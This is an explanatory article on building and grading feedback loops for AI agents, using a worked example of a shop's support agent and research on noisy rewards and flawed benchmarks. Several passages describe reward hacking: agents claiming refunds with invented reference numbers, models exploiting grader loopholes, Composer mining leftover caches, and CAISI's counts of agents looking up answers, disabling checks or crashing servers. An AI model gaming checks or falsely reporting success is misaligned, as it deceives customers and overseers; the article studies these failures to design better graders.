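# Designing feedback loops for AI agents: who gives feedback, how often, and how to separate signal from noise

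## What a feedback loop for an AI agent consists of

In a feedback loop for an AI agent, the results of the agent's work change how it works afterwards. An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. The model is nearly always a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, and the tools are ordinary software, such as a search function, a command line or a payment system. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contrasts agents with chatbots. A chatbot takes a question and returns an answer, while an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs input from a person.

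That inner cycle already contains some feedback, since the agent reacts to what its tools return, but the effect ends with the task. Language models do not adapt their own parameters to new tasks, as Gao, Geng and colleagues note in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), so an agent with no further loop can repeat the same mistake on a later task. Someone has to build a way to judge the agent's work and a way to change the agent based on that judgment.

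### One ticket, from action to change

Every worked example uses the same invented online shop, with the same invented numbers. The shop has an agent on its support desk that can read order records, look up the shop's policies, write to customers and issue refunds. The agent handles 10,000 tickets a week and takes 20 steps on each, or 200,000 steps a week. It actually resolves 80% of the tickets, so 8,000 customers a week get the right result and 2,000 do not. The shop's reviewers have 100 hours a week between them. Reading the record of one ticket takes six minutes, so they can review 1,000 tickets a week.

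The shop cannot observe the 80% directly. It is the share that a careful reviewer with all the facts would count as resolved, and the shop sees only the results of its own judging methods.

For example, a customer writes to a shop's AI agent that a kettle arrived broken. The agent opens the order, reads the refund policy, asks for a photo, issues a $40 refund and sends a confirmation. The environment is everything the agent acts on, in this case the shop's systems and the customer. A step is one action and what the environment returns. An episode is the complete attempt, from instruction to finish, and a transcript is the record of its messages, actions and results.

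A person or a program then has to check what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide to testing agents, distinguishes two places to look, the transcript and the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end the transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the kettle example, the place to look is the payment record.

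A grader is anything that turns the observation into a score or a comment. It can be an environment check, a person, an AI judge or a reward model. An environment check computes the score from the state of the world, such as a test result or a database entry. An AI judge is a language model that scores or criticises another model's work. Developers train a reward model on human or AI judgments to predict the score those judges would give.

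One episode can have several graders. A guide from Anthropic gives a theoretical example in which a frustrated customer asks for a refund. Software checks that the ticket is marked resolved and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was no more than $100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A language model uses a rubric, a written list of criteria, to judge whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and followed the policy it had looked up. Most real set-ups use fewer graders. The graders can give conflicting results. An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but never issues the refund has failed, but it did better than one that fails at the first message, and the guide recommends partial credit for such cases.

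At the end of the loop, the score or comment changes the agent. Gao and colleagues write this as a single function:

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

Here Π is the current agent, τ is the trajectory (in effect the transcript), r is the feedback, which may be a number or text, and Π′ is the agent that attempts the next task. Π includes the model, the instructions and memory, the tools, and the way these parts fit together. The formula includes r but not the true result of the episode, so a grader that scores failures as successes, or successes as failures, passes its errors on to the agent.

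### Three things that feedback can change

The most lasting change is to the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it that determine what it produces. The usual method for learning from scores is reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, a grader gives each episode a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make actions from episodes that scored above average more likely and actions from those below average less likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the language model as the "policy", the field's term for the part of the system that picks the next action.

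Many recent papers on agents use a version called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Suppose the shop builds a copy of its systems, with a simulated customer, and lets the agent attempt the kettle ticket eight times, the group size in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026). Six attempts earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, for an average of 0.75. Subtracting the average gives each success +0.25 and each failure −0.75. Some versions, including the one in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training applies an attempt's resulting number to every word the agent wrote in it, in good steps and bad, which is a crude way to assign credit. Even so, *MulFeRL* (2026) proves that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the update locally raises the likelihood of the successful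 attempts relative to the failed ones.

The method learns only from differences between each attempt's score and the group average. If all eight attempts succeed, every difference is zero and the method learns nothing from the group. *AceGRPO* (2026) works through this case and the matching one where all attempts fail. If every ticket had the same 80% chance of success, about 17% of groups of eight (0.8 to the eighth power) would be wasted this way. Real tickets vary in difficulty, and a mix of very easy and very hard ones would waste more groups.

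A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the text the model works from, either its standing instructions or a memory of earlier episodes. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) divides an agent into prompt, memory and parameters, and describes methods that keep the parameters frozen and rely on feedback in plain language instead. Reflexion (2023) is an early example. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), it starts with only a signal of success or failure, has a language model write a lesson (for example, to recommend the comedies the user mentioned instead of horror films), and stores the lesson for later use. The shop's equivalent might be a note to ask whether an item was a gift before refunding the card that paid for it. The note takes effect on the next ticket, and a manager can read or delete it.

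Text stored in memory takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and the model has to process it again each time. Weights don't take up that space, but updating them requires a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on others. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches under the same protocol. It gave a model with nine billion parameters 109 tasks from four environments, including issues in one code repository and faulty queries for one database, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. Average success was 28.8% with no adaptation. Keeping transcripts of earlier attempts in the context raised it to 49.4%, and also updating the weights with GRPO raised it to 51.6%.

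Most of that gain came from memory, which took much less work than updating the weights. Agents with memory alone saved effort by looking things up less often, but they also frequently skipped inspecting and verifying the task. Weight updates with GRPO helped restore those checks, though the averages barely show this effect. The results are limited evidence because they come from one fairly small model on 109 tasks, and old transcripts should help most when tasks share an environment, as these did. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite a comparison on an adversarial instruction-following task in which weight updates worked better.

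Feedback can also arrive in time to change the outcome of the episode it concerns. For example, a refund call returns an error and the agent tries again with the right order number, a customer points out that the photo was in the first message, or a supervisor stops a payment. Both *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguish such corrections within an episode from improvements that carry over to later ones. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, most often to supply missing technical context or a correction.

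A single event can feed all of these channels. A supervisor who stops a wrong payment corrects one ticket. If she also adds a line to the agent's instructions, she changes how it handles later tickets. If the transcript goes into the training data with a low reward, it also influences the next version of the model.

### Why an agent is harder to judge than a chatbot

To judge a chatbot's answer, a reviewer reads a question and a reply, but an agent's transcript can be very long. The coding agents in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection* could take up to 100 turns and fill a window of 131,072 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 English words. The shop's tickets are much shorter, but a reviewer who has six minutes to read 20 steps still gets only 18 seconds per step.

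Small mistakes also compound over a long task. If each of the 20 steps had an independent 1% chance of an error that ruined the ticket, the agent would resolve about 82% of tickets, close to the shop's 80%. A reviewer who picked single steps at random would still find 99 in 100 of them sound. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a task can fail even when almost every step in the transcript looks fine.

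The customer sees even less than the reviewer, because the lookups and payment calls are hidden. An agent could send the same friendly closing message after a correct refund, a refund to the wrong card or no refund at all. An agent can also reach a good result by a path that looks wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written but got the simulated customer a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen.

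Some actions can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls by agents were irreversible, and gives an email to a customer as an example. Claude classified the calls, and close to half came from software engineering, where actions are comparatively easy to undo. The support agent must take at least 10,000 irreversible steps a week, because it writes to a customer at least once per ticket. At a rate of 0.8%, it would take only 1,600. The eight attempts at the kettle ticket needed a copy of the shop's systems because replies can't be undone, so the agent can't send a real customer eight different ones to learn which is best.

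Results may also come late. A customer who got a polite message but no refund may dispute the charge a month later, after the agent has closed another 40,000 tickets. In other work, the grading itself is slow. *AceGRPO* is about agents that do machine-learning engineering, where scoring one attempt often means running a full training pipeline. That is too slow for reinforcement learning that needs many fresh attempts.

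### Where the feedback comes from

*A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) sorts feedback by source into four types: internal, external, multi-agent and human.

Internal feedback comes from the agent itself, as when the support agent checks its draft reply against the refund policy before sending it. This feedback takes few resources and is always available. The survey classes Reflexion as internal feedback, and its comparison table gives a rough idea of the gains. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent succeeded 40% of the time without Reflexion, and 48%, 52% and 54% of the time after one, two and three rounds with it. The label fits only loosely, because Reflexion's lessons start from a success signal that the environment supplies. The figures therefore don't establish how much a model gains from criticism that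 contains no outside information.

External feedback is information from outside the agent, such as a compiler's error message, a search result, a game's score or, for the shop, an entry in the payment system. It can include things the agent could not have worked out alone, but it is only as reliable as its source. Multi-agent feedback comes from other agents. They may divide up roles, with one writing and another reviewing, or argue until they agree. Liu and colleagues warn that such groups can agree on a wrong answer.

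Other surveys classify feedback differently. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) uses only two types, internal and external. The four-way scheme is awkward for anyone choosing graders because its external type includes both compilers and independent feedback models, while AI judges are placed under human feedback, as a way to save human labour. Compilers and language models go wrong in quite different ways. For design purposes, it is more useful to classify feedback by whether the judgment comes from a check on the environment, a person or another AI system.

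Human feedback, the survey's remaining type, consists of instructions, corrections or preferences between alternatives. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) adds that people can give it before a task, for instance by criticising a plan, as well as during or after the task. Its weakness is that people can review only so much. The shop's reviewers can read 1,000 of the week's 10,000 transcripts, and a random sample of that size would include about 200 of the 2,000 failures. Reading everything would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working full time. The shop has to rely on other graders for the remaining 9,000 tickets or leave them unscored.

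## How errors in a score change what the agent learns

Most of the shop's scores have to come from a grader that is cheaper than its reviewers but makes more mistakes. The effect of those mistakes depends on what causes them. Random errors occur by chance, regardless of how the agent resolved the ticket. A constant bias shifts every score by the same amount. Errors can also depend on the agent's behaviour, as when a certain phrase in a reply makes the grader accept it, and then the agent can learn to produce the error. Research papers usually call a grader a verifier, a false accept a false positive, and a false reject a false negative.

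### What random errors do to a measurement

Suppose the shop's cheap grader accepts 15% of failed tickets and rejects 10% of resolved ones. In a normal week it accepts 7,200 of the 8,000 resolved tickets and 300 of the 2,000 failed ones. That makes 7,500 accepted tickets, so the shop sees a success rate of 75% when the true rate is 80%. With a false accept rate a, a false reject rate b and a true success rate p, the general formula is:

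observed rate = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

For the shop, the observed rate is 0.15 + 0.75p, so each percentage point of real improvement raises the score by only 0.75 points. If a new version of the agent increases true success from 80% to 84%, the observed rate goes from 75% to 78%.

A smaller gain takes more tickets to detect. The usual approximation for the number of tickets per version, where q₁ and q₂ are the two rates under comparison, is:

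n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₂ − q₁)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set a 5% chance of detecting a difference when the versions are equally good (in a two-sided test) and an 80% chance of detecting the gain when it is real. The shop would need about 1,440 tickets per version with perfect scores, but needs about 3,130 with the cheap grader.

The cheap grader is still the faster way to compare the two versions. Reviewers with perfect judgment would need nearly three weeks to read the 2,880 tickets required. The grader needs 6,260 tickets, but the shop receives that many in less than a week. The shop can make up for the grader's errors by grading more tickets, as long as those errors are random.

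The shop can also undo the distortion by solving the formula for p, which gives (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b). An observed 78% then becomes (0.78 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 84%. The shop has to estimate a and b from an audit sample, a random set of tickets that careful reviewers score, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. If it estimated a as 0.10, it would convert the original 75% into 81% instead of 80%. The correction also assumes that a and b are the same for the new and old versions.

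A constant bias does less harm. Suppose a rubric gives every ticket 0.05 points for a greeting that the shop's software inserts automatically. Scoring more tickets will not remove those points, but they cancel out when the shop compares two versions of the agent, and GRPO removes them when it subtracts the group's average. They matter when the shop compares the score with a fixed target, such as a rule that no version goes live below 80%.

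### Why more data cannot expose a trick

Now suppose the agent comes across a reply that confirms a refund and quotes an invented reference number. It never resolves a ticket, but the grader accepts it 95% of the time. Honest work gets accepted 75% of the time. If the agent uses the trick on a share x of its tickets and works honestly on the rest, then:

observed rate = 0.75 + 0.20x

true success rate = 0.80(1 − x)

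At x = 0.15 the observed rate is 78%, the same as the shop would see after the real improvement to 84%, but the true success rate has dropped to 68%. Scoring a million tickets would let the shop measure the 78% more precisely, but it still couldn't tell which of the two had happened without different information, such as the payment record.

Even an agent that resolved every ticket would score only 90%, because the grader rejects a tenth of resolved tickets. Using the trick every time scores 95%, so training that fully maximizes this score leads to an agent that always uses the trick and helps nobody.

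An audit at the start of training would hardly reveal the danger. If the agent used the trick on 50 of the week's 10,000 tickets, the overall false accept rate would be about 17% instead of 15%. By the end of training, the rate would be 95%. An error rate measured on one version of the agent may not hold for later versions, because training changes the agent's behaviour.

### Training on random errors

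In training, a resolved ticket earns an average reward of 1 − b and a failed one an average of a. The difference, 1 − a − b, is what the agent learns from. Statisticians call it Youden's index, or J, and for the shop's grader it is 0.75. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how fast GRPO should learn from such scores. For an agent that can only succeed or fail, and in terms of its true success rate p, the equation is:

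dp/dt = η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed scores. If J is above zero, success rises towards 100%, though more slowly when the grader is noisier. If J is zero, the scores contain no information and the agent drifts. If J is below zero, training makes the agent worse. By this equation, the shop's agent at 80% success would learn about 69% as fast as it would with a perfect grader.

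Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped unit test results at fixed rates and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems.

| False accept rate | False reject rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
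| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning. With error rates close to those of the shop's grader, training gained 5.8 points, compared with 8 points with clean scores. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training.

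At the same J of 0.3, false accepts did more damage than false rejects. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast learning converges late in training, but their late-stage rates favour a grader that never rejects good work, which is the opposite of what happened. The early stage of training explains the result better. When 87% of attempts fail, a grader that accepts 70% of failures records many false successes. This raises σ to about 0.44, compared with 0.19 for a grader whose only errors are false rejects, and makes learning less than half as fast as with that grader. By the same equation, false rejects would be the more harmful random error for an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time, though Rad and colleagues did not test such an agent.

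A designer who knows the error rates can also correct the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same formula and proposes two methods. The first replaces each reward r with (r − a) / (1 − a − b). For the shop, an accepted ticket would count as 1.13 and a rejected one as −0.20, so the average reward would be 1 for resolved tickets and 0 for failed ones. The designer has to apply this correction after GRPO has compared the attempts in a group, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would undo it.

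The second method needs only the false reject rate, b. It gives accepted attempts a weight of b and rejected ones b − 1, or 0.10 and −0.90 for the shop. The weights average zero over resolved tickets and −0.75 over failed ones, so training makes failed attempts less likely and on average leaves successful ones alone. This method was more stable when the noise was heavy or the estimated rates were inaccurate.

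With random errors at a = 0.10 and b = 0.20, both methods performed nearly as well in mathematics as training on clean rewards. Cai and colleagues then made the errors depend on the format of the answer. The false accept rate stayed at 20%, while the false reject rate was 5% for ordinary formats and 45% for risky ones, such as decimals. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics tests before training and 17.6% after uncorrected training. It averaged 31.2% with one correction method and 31.9% with the other.

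The uncorrected result is hard to reconcile with the theory of Rad and colleagues. J was 0.75 for the ordinary formats and 0.35 for the risky ones, so training should have helped, if slowly, but it did harm. Part of the reason may be that, in this experiment, a given answer to a given problem got the same wrong score every time.

### Errors that a model learns to produce

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built graders with known loopholes to see which ones a model would find. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on long sums of decimal numbers. With correct scoring, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. One version of the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python".

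The "python" loophole did far more damage than the "Certainly" one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports a final success rate of 85.6% with clean scores, 64.3% with the "Certainly" loophole and 0.6% with the "python" loophole. A model that opened with "Certainly" still did the sum, mostly correctly, but it stopped improving once every attempt earned a reward, because there was nothing left to learn from. A model that wrote "python" produced something that looked like code, followed by an invented output, and training rewarded this until the model could no longer do sums.

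Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with conditional advantage, their term for how much better or worse than the group the attempts containing the trigger really are, on average. Common triggers led to collapse if this value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers tended to die out during training if the value was negative, but could spread alongside correct work if it was positive.

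The shop's invented reference number has about the worst value possible, because it never resolves a ticket, while 80% of attempts overall do. The shop's best protection is that the agent seldom invents one. A phrase such as "your refund is on its way" would more likely stall learning than reverse it, because the agent writes it mostly after issuing a refund.

The grader's initial error rate poorly predicted these outcomes. In another version, the grader accepted answers within a set distance of the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues cut that range in half, accepting only answers on one side of the correct one, the grader made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, most clearly OLMo. The models probably learned from the one-sided range to aim too high or too low.

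False rejects did less harm even in an extreme case. A grader that rejected every answer in English began with a false reject rate near 100%. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, OLMo got past the language detector by repeating words, and both then learned arithmetic, though late. A model can learn to avoid false rejects only if the grader accepts some correct answers. If the shop's grader rejected every gift-card refund, all eight attempts at such a ticket would score zero and the agent would learn nothing about gift cards.

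Using a correct grader at every tenth training step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but stopping the collapse required one at every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Why some studies find noise harmless and others destructive

Two papers that appeared within weeks of each other have contradictory titles. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. They randomly selected groups of attempts and reversed every score in them, so that passes became fails and fails became passes. Without this noise, the trained model averaged 0.890 on 90 other problems. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by two. These estimates come from three to six runs per setting, and at 20%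 noise the data are also compatible with a loss of 2.9 points.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) used a different kind of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, it replaced correct reference answers in mathematics with wrong answers that the model had given. The average score on five tests fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong references and by 9.8 points with 100%.

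The type of noise explains most of the disagreement. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the scores in a group, they exactly reversed what the model would have learned from that group. But they drew the noise afresh each time a problem came up, so at a noise rate of 20% the model still got the correct signal four times out of five. With a wrong reference answer, the scorer makes the same error every time the problem comes up. It rejects the right answer and rewards a mistake that the model already tends to make. Gupta and Joshi report that the correction requiring only the false reject rate failed on these errors, even when it had the true rates.

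The effect of errors also depends on whether they hit a whole group or single attempts. At a 10% error rate, the best score of Qwen3 8B was 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed the scores of whole groups and 0.864 when they reversed those of single attempts, compared with 0.900 on clean scores. The single-attempt setting had only two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Errors in single attempts scramble the comparison within a group. The shop's grader scores each ticket separately, so single-attempt errors are the more relevant case.

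Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the model and the training method. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. They also report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in work by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026).

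In that second study, El Mansouri and colleagues trained the model for a fixed number of passes and penalised it for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard called a KL penalty. The analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts lasting harm in that case, because J affects the point at which the penalty stops learning. The second study also left out clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

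Real graders don't fit neatly into either category. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with AI judges that predicted whether the code would pass. The model's true score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. They trained the model only once with each judge, and the experiment doesn't establish what the model had learned to exploit, if anything.

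A model does not always learn to exploit a loophole in its scoring. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhang (2026) in which incomplete unit tests added 8.4 points to the training reward but only 0.2 to accuracy on other problems. The share of solutions wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 steps, so the errors inflated the score without teaching the model to seek them out.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a support agent. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most use mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for agents that work over many steps. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) comes somewhat closer because it studies agents that learn from scores given by a model that reads images and text. There too, false accepts lowered the final training score more than false rejects did.

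### Improvement from rewards that contain no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and got a result that seems to contradict this analysis. A coin flip as grader has a = b = 0.5, so J is zero and the model should have learned nothing. But according to Gupta and Joshi, its score on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

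Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which they argue amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to leaked test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that the training activates memorised answers.

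*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It finds that clipping has too small an effect to teach the model anything, and argues that updates on random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. Gupta and Joshi note that it also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which leaks into Qwen's training data can't explain.

Whichever explanation is right, a model can improve on a test during training without learning anything from its grader. Gupta and Joshi recommend a control run with random rewards, more than one family of models, and test problems newer than the model. The shop could run the control in its simulated copy of the support desk by training a second agent with rewards decided by coin flips, then crediting the grader only with improvement beyond that agent's.

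## Feedback from tests, records and later outcomes

If an agent invents a reference number for a refund it never made, a program can catch this by looking up the order in the payment records, while a grader that reads only the agent's reply can be fooled. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls such unfounded claims of completion "false success" and studies them on tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation that scores agents by checking the database, regardless of what they wrote.

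An environment check like this takes almost no compute to run, so the shop can apply it to all 10,000 tickets a week. Anthropic recommends such checks wherever the task allows them. They are hard to write because a program tests exactly what its author wrote down, which may not be what the author wanted.

### Writing a check on the refund record

The author starts with the end state that a correct attempt must leave behind. Anthropic found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls were too brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated. The end state should therefore describe records, not steps. Suppose the shop's policy grants a full refund, to the original payment method, for anything that arrives broken. For the $40 kettle, an attempt passes if all of these hold:

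- The payment processor lists exactly one refund against the order and has processed it.
- The refund is for $40.
- The money went to the card that paid for the kettle.
- No other order, payment or customer record changed.

The program reads the processor's records because the agent can't edit them. The agent sets the ticket's status, so if the program read that instead, an agent that marked every ticket as resolved would always pass.

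*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives three rules for comparing end states. The check should accept every state that a correct solution could produce, cover records that should not change, and require a state that trivial actions can't reach. Tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, broke the last rule. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o.

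The shop has tickets like that too. If a customer wants a refund for worn shoes, the check should confirm that the agent gave no refund and that a reply went out. The shop still needs such tickets in its test set, because an agent that trains only on tickets where a refund is due may learn to refund everyone.

The kettle check still accepts some tickets that were handled wrongly and rejects some that were handled correctly. Suppose the customer paid $25 by card and $15 with a gift card. The agent correctly refunds each amount to its original payment method, but the check rejects the ticket because it finds two refunds. Checking the total refunded to each payment method would fix this.

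Now suppose the customer sends a photo of a broken kettle of a different brand, and the agent refunds $40 anyway. All four conditions hold, so the check accepts a refund that the customer should not have received. This error is harder to fix because no record on a live ticket shows whether the customer's kettle is broken. In the simulated copy of the support desk, the shop decides whether it is broken and can store the correct end state with the ticket.

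### Trying the check on known attempts

Anthropic advises making a reference solution for every task, a known good result that passes all the graders. For the shop, an employee issues the kettle refund by hand in the simulated copy and confirms that the check accepts it. The employee then produces bad attempts, such as a refund of $400, two refunds of $40, a refund to someone else's card, a correct refund with a changed delivery address, and a friendly message with no refund. The check should reject each one for the right reason.

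Skipping this step can lead to misleading scores. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after fixes and a switch to less restrictive software around the model. These changes were made together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the grader. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task with no passes in many attempts is usually broken.

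Handmade attempts cover only the mistakes someone thought of, so the shop also needs real attempts. A reinforcement learning guide from NVIDIA suggests scoring 50 to 100 of the model's own outputs before training and comparing the scores with one's own judgment. Reviewing 100 tickets would take the shop ten hours and turn up about 20 failures, enough to expose a badly broken check but too few to measure a good one precisely. Even if the check rejected all 20, its false accept rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A full week of reviewing would turn up about 200 failures, and if the check rejected all of them, the limit would fall to 1.5%. The false reject rate is easier to estimate because four in five tickets are successes.

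### Faults in respected tests

The best-documented errors are in SWE-bench, a set of tests for coding agents. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix. Its change passes only if it succeeds on hidden tests, many of which came with the original programmer's fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

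Those reviews missed many flawed problems. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one problem was to make a diagram tool read type hints. Its tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which was not in the description, so correct fixes without that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that were missing from the description.

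The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% applies only to them and amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description alone, an honest agent could score at most about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled an option from the project's release notes that the tests required but the description did not. Tests that reject honest solutions can still accept remembered ones, so using such tests in training would reward memorization.

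The audit looked only at problems that o3 often failed, so it was bound to find mostly false rejects. SWE-bench also has false accepts. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that inadequate tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew that advice later the same year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole set is broken. This could be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

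The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. One likely reason is that some tests check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Another is copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

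Checks for customer service tasks were also unreliable. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy given to the agent. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models.

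These faults lasted for years in tests that many laboratories used and could inspect. Far fewer people will inspect the shop's own check, so its first version will probably be wrong in places. The shop may find those errors by studying a strong model's failed attempts. In SWE-bench, three engineers reviewed each problem and missed faults that became much easier to find once there were many such attempts to study.

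### Scale, and answers left lying around

Developers accept these risks because automatic checks let them train on far more attempts than people could review. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model on about 1.2 million attempts scored by 21 checking programs. The shop's reviewers would need 23 years to read that many attempts at six minutes each.

Developers can also generate tasks automatically. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the code editor company Cursor, describes one method used to train the company's coding model. An agent deletes one feature from a working codebase that has a large set of tests, while keeping the rest of the code functional. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests determine its reward. The method also provides attempts with known results without extra work, because the original code should pass the tests and the stripped code should fail them.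 Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, though not all of them involved deleted features.

Deleting a feature can leave traces of it behind. In one task, Composer found a type checker's leftover cache, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring tools but doesn't say how often they happened.

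The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published rates of cheating by AI agents on evaluations. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes how CAISI searched its old transcripts with an AI tool and had people confirm each successful case. The rates are lower bounds because the tool can miss cases.

| Test | How agents cheated | Share of transcripts |
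|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The high rate on CVE-Bench probably comes from its checks. Agents were supposed to exploit a specific security flaw, but the scoring system checked only for an effect on the server, such as a crash. GPT-4o crashed the server by sending endless random data. A crash can have many causes, just as a ticket can be marked resolved for many reasons.

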